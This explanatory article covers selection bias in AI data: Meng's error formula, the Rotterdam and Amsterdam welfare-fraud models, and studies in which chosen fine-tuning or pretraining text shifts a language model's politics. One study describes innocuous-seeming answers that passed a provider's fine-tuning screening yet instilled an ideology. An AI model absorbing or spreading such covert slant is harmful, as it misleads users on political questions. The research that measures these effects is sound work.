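# Selective data and predetermined AI conclusions: cherry-picked training and evaluation data

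## How the choice of data can decide a result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw their conclusions from examples, such as past loans, photographs, web pages, test questions or spreadsheet rows. Developers, analysts or an institution's routines determine which examples a system gets, and this selection can decide the answer before any computation starts. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. It arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the quantity being estimated. A survey about smartphone ownership that people can answer only on a smartphone will put ownership at 100%, no matter how many people reply.

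Cherry-picking is a narrower term than selection, and means choosing data or results to reach a particular outcome. In *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains it using the definition of a probability as the number of cases of interest divided by the number of all cases. The cherry-picker changes the denominator, and sometimes the numerator too, to push the probability towards 0 or 1. People often select data without any such aim. When outsiders don't know why someone chose the data, "selective" is the safer word because it describes the data without implying a motive.

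### Where selection enters

The most familiar way that the choice of data affects a result is through training data, the examples developers use to set a model's parameters. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts the outcome of lawsuits. If its developers trained it on cases from a few jurisdictions, it may do well there but badly in courts with different precedents and procedures. According to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), about 45% of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Programs trained on it were worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. For language models, which are trained on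 text, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines data selection bias as the systematic error that comes from the choice of training text.

Selection can also affect the evaluation data, the examples on which developers score a finished model. This changes what people believe about the model but not the model itself. Suresh and Guttag cite commercial face-analysis programs that performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women. These women made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark (a fixed set of tasks or datasets for comparing models) and 4.4% in another. A program that got all of their faces wrong could still have scored above 92% on either benchmark. A company can also select the model instead of the test, by trying many versions and reporting only the one that scores highest.

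Selection can also decide the result of a single analysis. An analyst has to choose the cases, the variables and the statistical model, which together are called a specification, and different specifications of one dataset can support opposite conclusions. The analyst may be a person or an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. Meng lists ways this goes wrong without any intent to cherry-pick, such as deleting "outliers" or, less obviously, checking the code three times only when the result looks undesirable. Such selective checking removes mistakes that work against the hoped-for answer but leaves those that favour it.

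### Neighbouring errors

An inspector who compares every record with its source will catch made-up cases but won't notice that data were selected, because the selected records can all be accurate.

Wrong labels are a different problem from missing data, and Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imagined engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. The detector had too few pictures of women to learn from, so collecting more shrinks the problem. The other engineer tries the same remedy on a model that rates women as weaker job candidates, but nothing changes, because the model learned from skewed human ratings and more ratings from the same people repeat the skew.

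Leakage, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data, raises scores because the model has already been trained on the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports this problem in a test of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved as early as 2019. It treated a question as probably leaked if all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, and removed 27.1% of the questions on that basis. The paper argues that leakage inflates accuracy without pushing forecasts in any one direction, whereas selection usually has a direction. But the filter also removes questions the models could answer easily without leakage, so the remaining questions are selected by how well the models performed, which is what the test is meant to measure.

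### Meng's identity

How much harm can selection do? For averages there is an exact answer, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived in a few lines. Take a population and give each member a marker, 1 for those in the data and 0 for the rest. Let f be the share of the population in the data. The average in the data minus the average in the population then equals the covariance between the marker and the outcome, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 marker with mean f is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

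error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between inclusion and outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. This is algebra. It holds for any way of gathering cases, provided the recorded values are correct.

Under simple random sampling ρ is close to zero, and the expected squared error of an average over m cases is about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn cases that would do as well:

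effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng's slides give an example from COVID-19 testing in New York State, with 19.4 million inhabitants and 10,000 tests. The share tested is about 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005. People at high risk are more likely to get tested. If the correlation between being at high risk and getting tested is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0005/0.9995 × 1/0.005², or about 20, which means the 10,000 tests are only about as informative as 20 tests of randomly chosen people.

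A correlation of 0.005 can substantially distort a result when nearly everybody is missing from the data. Suppose half the population has some trait. With these numbers, about 6.1 in every 10,000 people with the trait enter the data, against 3.9 in every 10,000 without it. The data will show the trait in 61% of cases instead of 50%, even though the textbook margin of error for 10,000 cases is about one percentage point either way.

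Gathering more cases in the same way barely helps. If the correlation stays at 0.005, a second batch of 10,000 tests raises the effective sample size from 20 to 40. But "the same way" perhaps more naturally means that the ratio of 6.1 to 3.9 stays the same. In that case, the correlation grows along with f, and the effective sample size stays at 20. The data still show 61% at any size, while the margin of error shrinks around that wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

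The figures from real polls are of this order. From a 2016 US election survey Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, carry as much information about Trump's share as a random sample of about 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people. Texas had 4,222 respondents and an effective sample size of 19. Vermont had 85 respondents and an effective sample size of 12. No state got beyond 22. The survey had reached a roughly similar share of voters everywhere, and the formula depends on the share and takes no notice of the headcount. (These numbers are for the sample before weighting; weights that used the election result itself removed most of the error.)

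Estimating ρ requires outside information, because everyone in the data has the same marker, 1. Chooi used the average correlation from 2016, which cut the typical error in the state estimates of Trump's share from 13 percentage points to 5. This worked because the pattern of non-response had changed little in eight years. Survey statisticians more often use a small random sample as a reference. They can then weight each case by how unlikely it was to be included, or predict the outcome for the people who are missing. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes these as different ways of shrinking ρ. Both require recorded characteristics that explain who was included.

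The most pointed objections to the formula came from Alex Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), whose own survey had been criticised on the basis of it. *Big data, big problems* was their response to the calculation that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses on COVID-19, gathered through Facebook, held no more usable information than 20 random ones. They conceded that the survey overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that its purpose was to track trends and compare places, and that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on one of its worst days. They also showed that ρ can rise as vaccination spreads even if nobody's willingness to respond changes, and that the formula counts false answers as if they were selection. These points seem right, and they mean that the comparison with 20 random responses applies only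 to estimating one average. The warning still holds for that kind of estimate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India the same survey programme, with a median of 25,000 responses, overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14.

A model's accuracy is also an average of ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones, so the identity applies to test scores as long as somebody can name the population of tasks the score is supposed to represent.

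### What a model learns from selected cases

A model fitted to selected cases learns the patterns of the selected population. *How to be fair?* (2024) gives an exact formula for the distortion when inclusion depends only on the outcome and group membership. Within each group, the odds of the outcome in the data equal the true odds multiplied by the inclusion rate for cases with the outcome and divided by the rate for cases without it. Suppose 10% of a group's cases are fraudulent, and a fraudulent case is three times as likely as an honest one to be included. The true odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9 in the data, so a model that fits the data perfectly will estimate the risk of fraud at 25%. More data selected the same way will make that estimate more precise but will not correct it. When inclusion depends only on recorded features, the relation between features and outcome stays correct for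 the kinds of cases that were included, but the model has to extrapolate to the kinds that were not.

Developers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part, and such a test won't reveal a skewed selection. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, point out that patients left out of a study are then absent from both parts. In the fraud example, the test part will also contain 25% fraud, so the model's 25% will look correct.

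In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between results on selected and representative data in credit scoring, where a lender learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay. In their simulation, a lender kept retraining its model on its own past acceptances. When the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, 1.4% of the loans it approved appeared likely to go bad. On a random sample of all applicants, the figure was about 21%. The simulation covered the milder case, in which the lender based its decisions only on recorded features. With real loans from Monedo, a company lending in Spain, the same kind of test had a smaller error, differing from the true bad-loan rate by 3.6 percentage points.

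### Three origins of selection

Meng's formula has no term for motive. A given ρ produces the same error whether someone chose the data to get the result they wanted, used whatever data was available, or received files that an institution had filtered years earlier. The cause still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy.

Developers routinely choose training data to make a model good at something, and there is nothing wrong with that in itself. Emory and Grossman compare two identical weighted dice, one used secretly by a gambler and the other built by students for a contest in which their teacher has allowed any means of rolling sixes. Only the gambler deceives anyone. It is wrong to choose data with the outcome in view and hide the choice. The remedy is to disclose the choice, or to have someone with no stake in the answer select the data beforehand. Collecting more data would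 help little while the same person decides what to keep.

When data is chosen for convenience, the fault is carelessness at most. An app that gathers data from smartphone owners under-represents older and poorer people, which its makers may never have considered. The remedy is to collect the missing cases or, failing that, to give more weight to the few that were included. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes such reweighting as the main correction in machine learning. It depends on accurate weights and cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing entirely.

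Inherited selection comes from an institution's past decisions, so it can occur even when the analyst leaves nothing out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. A court wants to know who would fail to appear for trial, but detained defendants had no chance to miss it, so the records hold outcomes only for those whom judges released. More thorough record-keeping cannot supply the missing outcomes, and finding out what would have happened can be expensive. When the lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, 66% of those loans went bad, compared with 39% among customers it had accepted in the normal way. Kozodoi and colleagues also tried cheaper substitutes. Reweighting the accepted applicants reduced the error in the estimated bad-loan rate only from 3.6 points to 3.2, while adding rejected applicants, with outcomes simulated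 from credit scores, reduced it to 1.3.

Courts and hospitals can rarely randomise so freely. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe a recovery. It relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened in the uncertain cases under different treatment, and it describes those guesses as imperfect.

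## Welfare-fraud models trained on past investigations: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. It gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and every year investigators checked about a thousand of the highest-scoring recipients. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others got home visits, in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. People could lose some or all of their benefits over even small errors.

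In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on the project, the city's team wrote that it hoped the model would reduce payments to people who had no right to them and make better use of investigators' time so that honest recipients would face fewer checks. The team put the possible savings at about €2 million a year. The city later added that the longer a change in someone's circumstances goes unnoticed, the more unpleasant the outcome is for that person.

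*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the code and the model file from Rotterdam, which also sent it the training data by accident. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, and Dutch language skills. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgements. For some of these, any remark in a comment field counted as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected the errors of the ones before it.

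### Who was in the training data

The city trained the version that reporters examined on 12,707 people it had previously investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. When the city picked recipients at random, it found violations in only about 21% of cases. The odds of a violation were therefore about even in the training data but 21 to 79 in the random sample. If both figures count violations the same way, violators were nearly four times as likely as other recipients to end up in the training data.

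The project team knew about this. Its draft report on earlier versions of the model, one of them trained on 25,926 cases, explains that nearly all past investigations had followed a signal, such as a tip from a resident. The team found violations in 50 to 60% of its historical cases, compared with 10 to 25% in earlier random samples, and warned that the model's results on the historical cases would not hold in practice. It also compared the investigated people with all recipients and found that most of the inputs differed between the two groups, a few dozen of them by enough to affect the model strongly.

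The version that reporters obtained was trained on three kinds of case. Some people had been investigated because of anonymous tips, others in "theme" investigations of a whole category, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and the rest in random checks.

The developers also introduced a little selection themselves. If someone had been investigated several times, they used that person's data from just before the first investigation that found a violation. A person whom investigators had cleared twice and caught once would therefore count as a violator. The developers also counted as a violation any case in which the city stopped or adjusted a benefit or reclaimed money, because the city's records did not always show whether someone had cheated on purpose. The model, which the press called a fraud model, was therefore also trained on honest mistakes.

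### Selective labels

This is an example of the selective-labels problem. The outcome, or label, is known only for people whom somebody chose to check. The city wanted to know P(violation | features), the probability that a person with certain recorded features has broken the rules. Its data could only teach a model P(violation | features, checked). The two are related as follows:

P(violation | features, checked) = P(violation | features) × P(checked | violation, features) / P(checked | features)

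The fraction at the end equals 1 if, among people with the same features, violators are just as likely as others to be checked. Random checks meet this condition. Checks prompted by tips usually don't, because a neighbour may have seen something that isn't in the city's files.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 5% of each group have broken the rules. The city checks 400 people from the first group at random. In the second group, it checks only the 100 people it received tips about.

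| | First group (random checks) | Second group (tip-offs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual violations | 50 | 50 |
| People checked | 400 | 100 |
| Violations found | 20 | 20 |
| Rate among people checked | 5% | 20% |
| Rate among everyone else | 5% | 3.3% |

A model trained on the checked cases will rate the second group as four times as risky as the first, although the groups are equally honest. Tips have already exposed 20 of the second group's 50 violators, so only 30 remain among the 900 people not yet checked (last row). If the city follows the model and checks more people from this group at random, it will find fewer violations per check than in the first group.

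Those disappointing results would eventually lower the group's score if the city fed them back into the model. Rotterdam's model made this harder because one of its more important inputs was a person's record of earlier investigations. In a 2017 trial, everyone in the high-risk group already appeared in the city's fraud records, even if only because of a single report, compared with 41% of all recipients. The project team warned that the model could create a self-reinforcing loop by repeatedly selecting the same people and overlooking others. The team also noticed that the strongest inputs mostly recorded contact with the city, such as letters and appointments, and wondered whether people with a lot of contact broke the rules more often or just got caught more often.

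Selection does not always distort a ranking, though. If tips had raised the odds of a violation by the same factor in every group, all the scores would have been too high but their order would have stayed the same, and Rotterdam used only the order. The gap between 50% and 21% therefore proves that the training data were selected, but not that the model ranked any particular group too high. Showing that would require knowing which groups were investigated because of tips and which were checked at random, and the city declined to give reporters those details. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical example in which men are checked at random and women after tips.

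### What reporters found when they ran the model

To isolate the effect of a single trait, Braun and colleagues made copies of the training data and changed that trait for everybody. For example, all 12,707 people were men in one copy and women in another. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the city's high-risk threshold, the top 10% of scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with poor Dutch, measured by about 20 inputs, were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Combinations of traits had larger effects. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

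The copies matter because simply comparing groups can mislead. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but changing the data to make everyone a parent of one child raised the number of flags by only 9%. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

Age had the most weight in the model, and young people scored highest. A representative dataset of this size would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52. Even if those 52 had been a random sample of young recipients, a violation rate estimated from them would have had a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores of the youngest recipients were unreliable. But the small number of young people in the data doesn't explain the whole age pattern, because scores kept falling with age among older recipients,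 and the data contained thousands of them.

These tests show how the model scored people, but not how often it was wrong about them. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so reporters could not check whether high-scoring groups had broken the rules more often. In its own evaluation, the city found the model 50% better than picking people at random. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right.

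In its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*, Rotterdam's independent auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam (the Court of Audit), warned that an input standing in for low literacy could bias the results, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The city accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations and suspended the model that year. The city later told the reporters that its own tests had led to conclusions similar to theirs.

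There is no evidence that anyone in Rotterdam wanted mothers or migrants to get high scores. The selection in the training data came mostly from years of decisions about whom to investigate, which officials had made for other purposes before there was a model to train. Carelessness also played a part. The code included a test for whether some groups were flagged too often, but the city confirmed that it never ran this test, although it did run similar ones. Those tests showed the city that some groups were over-represented. It removed some of the inputs and kept using the model, changing the selection of inputs four times before giving up on it.

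### Checking people at random

The remedy for selective labels is to check some people at random and keep their results separate. Rotterdam did this fairly well in its 2017 trial. The team drew 151 people from the thousand with the highest risk scores and 101 at random from all recipients, then mixed the two lists so that investigators didn't know which list each person came from. The investigators stopped a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-risk cases and 30.7% of the random ones.

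The team concluded that the model worked, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the model were useless (p = 0.13). To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the city would have needed about 380 people in each group. The team had asked for at least 300 in total and got about 250. The gap was clearer for benefits that the city stopped altogether (22.5% against 8.9%) and is unlikely to be due to chance. High scorers were also more likely than the random group to have left welfare for a job or a course before anyone could check them. The team suspected that frequent contact with the city predicts both stopped benefits and leaving for work or study, and that the model had learned only the link to stopped benefits.

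Random checks can also show how well human selection works. Rotterdam had earlier found violations in 24.3% of a random sample of 771 recipients. When officials instead targeted men living alone, they found violations in 27.2% of almost 4,000 investigations, a rate only slightly higher than in the random sample.

Most of the people subjected to a random check have done nothing wrong, and some will find it humiliating. Random checks also find only the violations that investigators can detect. Rotterdam's team noted that its usual method was poor at uncovering undeclared partners, and random sampling doesn't fix that. Using results before all the investigations are complete can also bias the sample slightly, if the easy cases finish first. In 2018 the team began to use results from a new random survey of 3,000 people when only about 1,000 investigations were complete, with a violation rate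 of 16%.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), Annemarie de Rotte, Rotterdam's director of income, said the city was now choosing welfare recipients for investigation at random while it worked on a new model.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam started work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, and took much more care over it. Smart Check assessed new welfare applications rather than people already receiving welfare. It was meant to take over the first screening, in which a caseworker decides which applications to investigate. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, wanted to check only the people who really needed checking. More than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and Bodaar said that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". Officials also expected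 to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam consulted outside experts and used only 15 inputs, leaving out age, gender and nationality. The city had less choice about the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reporters who analysed the model with the city's help found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. That figure may differ from the share that truly needed investigating, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

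Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group for investigation. It tested the first model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

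The team then reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the remaining applications. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly vanished. Parents had already been more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. Amsterdam's weights made the two nationality groups within the data more alike but, unlike weights that correct for selection bias, did not make the data resemble incoming applications.

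The live pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

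The surplus of "investigation worthy" cases in the training data explains well why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which it flagged an application. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the reporters do not claim to know the cause. Fewer than 1,600 applications were divided into groups, so chance may have contributed.

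In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very hard to defend a pilot that had shown "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Some critics would not have accepted even a better version. In 2022 a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had told the city that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

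Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision for another reason. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. They again choose which applications to send to investigators, and the city will usually never learn whether investigating the others would have found anything.

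## Political slant in language models from selected text

Rotterdam could measure how far its training data differed from a random sample of welfare recipients. There is no such sample for political text. People disagree about how much of a fair collection should criticise a government or praise free markets, so nobody can calculate the correlation between inclusion and outcome in Meng's formula. Researchers instead train copies of one model on different selections of text and compare the copies. This can show how much the choice of text changed the answers, but not which copy is neutral.

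Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). Pretraining a large model many times would cost too much, so most experiments train an existing model further on selected text.

### One model, two encyclopedias

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest of these comparisons in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They picked 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its language model, Grok. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3 on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, then tested both on the same political debates.

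In each debate, another language model played a user with an assigned political outlook and argued for a position over five turns. The topics were the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire. A panel of models then judged whether Qwen3's replies endorsed the user's arguments. In a sample of 100 replies, the panel's judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

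After training on Wikipedia, the smaller version of Qwen3 endorsed left-wing users' arguments more often than right-wing users' arguments, by 13.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. After training on Grokipedia, it endorsed right-wing users' arguments more often, by 1.2 points. For a version four times as large, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

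The Wikipedia text barely changed the smaller model's leaning, perhaps because Qwen3 had already seen plenty of Wikipedia in pretraining. Nearly all of the change came from Grokipedia. This is strong evidence that the choice of text can remove a slant of this size, but weaker evidence about selection in the strict sense, because Grokipedia is not just a subset of Wikipedia. The two differ in wording as well as in which facts they include.

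### A few hundred chosen answers

A far smaller dataset can also shift a model's political slant, even on topics the data don't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A judge model scored each reply on a scale from 0 to 100 between right and left.

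They also tried smaller datasets that a business might plausibly use. The table gives the average shift on topics outside the training data.

| Training answers | Number | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 18.6 points to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 16.8 points to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 13.5 points to the right |
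| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 13.1 points to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity and inclusion | 50 | 15.2 points to the left |

A company could produce the last of these by accident. It might fine-tune a model to answer personnel questions in its house style, without any political aim, and would have little reason to test the result on environmental policy.

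Judge models from three other providers gave almost the same pattern of scores. The size of the effect is less certain. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Google's smaller Gemma-3, the shifts were only 4 points to the right and 9 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the effect of the left-leaning set, and the right-leaning set still produced a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas. Fifty slanted examples would presumably do much less in a large and varied training set than they did alone.

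Nearly all of these answers were written for the purpose, but *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) came closer to selecting from existing text. The researchers collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A large model, Llama 3 70B, rated every post from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the desired ideology, and the researchers filtered the posts by these ratings. This is cherry-picking by the definition used here, though they were open about it. They ended up with 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples, and could fine-tune two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics processor.

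Training on the bare posts worked poorly. The models' political slant shifted clearly only after Llama 3 70B wrote an instruction for each post that the post could answer. The team then had Llama 3 70B write the replies too, in pairs with one marked as better. Models trained on these preference datasets, which contained only 2,800 and 2,300 examples, gave more coherent answers, but the posts now served only as prompts for synthetic text.

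*PoliTune* shows its shifts only in charts, and part of the evidence is GPT-4's scores for replies to five prompts, two of them identical. In one sample answer about its ideology, a model trained on the left-leaning posts wrote "I'm a libertarian, I believe in the rule of law". The direction of the effect is believable, but the data don't allow a good estimate of its size.

The idea goes back at least to early 2023, when David Rozado created RightWingGPT by fine-tuning a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to give the opposite of ChatGPT's left-leaning answers. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his list of the views he meant it to favour, including low taxes and the traditional family. He later added LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, he gave 11 political tests to all three, and each model's answers shifted in the intended direction.

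### What a questionnaire score is worth

The first RightWingGPT was trained partly on answers to political test questions, so a right-wing score on the same tests may only reflect leakage. According to Rozado's own description, quoted in the forum post *The Crazy Years*, the training data consisted of 489 long answers on political subjects and 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests. The test answers made up more than 40% of the examples.

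A more general weakness of questionnaires is that fine-tuning can change a model's score regardless of what the text is about. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found this in Gemma and Llama 3. Control texts produced a significant shift in 75 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the score was for social or economic views, compared with 50 to 75% for the texts whose influence was being tested.

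A difference between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning therefore proves little. Comparing two copies trained on opposing texts in the same format is much safer, because a general effect of fine-tuning should push both copies the same way. In the experiments with economics answers, the left- and right-leaning copies moved apart, which a general effect alone should not cause. But the "balanced" economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues think this happened because balanced economics is to the right of where GPT-4.1 started. That may be so, but a side effect of fine-tuning could have produced the same shift.

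Some of a measured shift may not be political. Graham and colleagues also asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose the "right-coded" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training. The training had apparently strengthened an association with the words themselves.

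Free text is a better guide than questionnaires to how people will experience a model. Rozado compared the vocabulary of models' answers with speeches in the US Congress, and LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT differed in the expected way. Ordinary chatbots were closer to Democrats' language, as were models that had only been pretrained, though to a lesser extent. The Manhattan Institute describes two other methods, based on the policies a model recommends and how warmly it writes about politicians on either side. The results agreed with those from questionnaires and congressional speech in showing that most chatbots leaned left, to varying degrees.

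Before training models on encyclopedias, Elbouanani and colleagues made simulated users of every political outlook defend the same conservative positions in debates, each with reasons typical of their side. By the last turn, the models had endorsed the arguments of left-wing users in 37.0% of cases and those of radical right-wing users in 10.8%. A questionnaire would not detect this difference because it records only which position a model takes, and all the users defended the same positions.

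Questionnaires seem to show the direction of a slant correctly but are a poor guide to its size in use. A judge model scored the answers of GPT-4.1's left- and right-leaning copies about 35 points apart out of 100. On OpinionsQA, a set of public opinion survey questions, the original model had a partisan score of 0.05, and fine-tuning moved it only to 0.01 or 0.07.

### Text that governments select

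In all these experiments, researchers chose text for its politics. In pretraining, much of the selection happens before a developer collects any data. A government that controls the press decides what newspapers print and which criticism is removed, and those decisions introduce selection bias into the text a company downloads from the web.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six connected studies, five of them about China. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's thought. They searched for copies of these articles in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages.

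The team compared documents in pairs by measuring the overlap between their sets of all five-word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, but people who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's website, or 12 times if copies of Wikipedia text found elsewhere are included. The overall percentage understates the problem, because web pages on unrelated subjects matter little for a question about Xi Jinping. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would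 still collect most of this material.

Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues tested these models indirectly. They gave the models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

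To find out whether such text changes answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model whose training data had included very little Chinese. One copy was trained on articles scripted by the government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country.

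The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because it separates the effect of the government's script from that of the general tone of Chinese newspapers. The 80% figure is easier to misread, since it measures how often an answer was more favourable but not by how much. The conditions also favoured a large effect, because the model knew little Chinese and text seen late in training tends to influence a model more.

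The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language had been used. Nine research assistants found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked, and larger models showed it more strongly than smaller ones. With an AI judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The team also reports replicating the result with the newest models available when the study appeared in May 2026.

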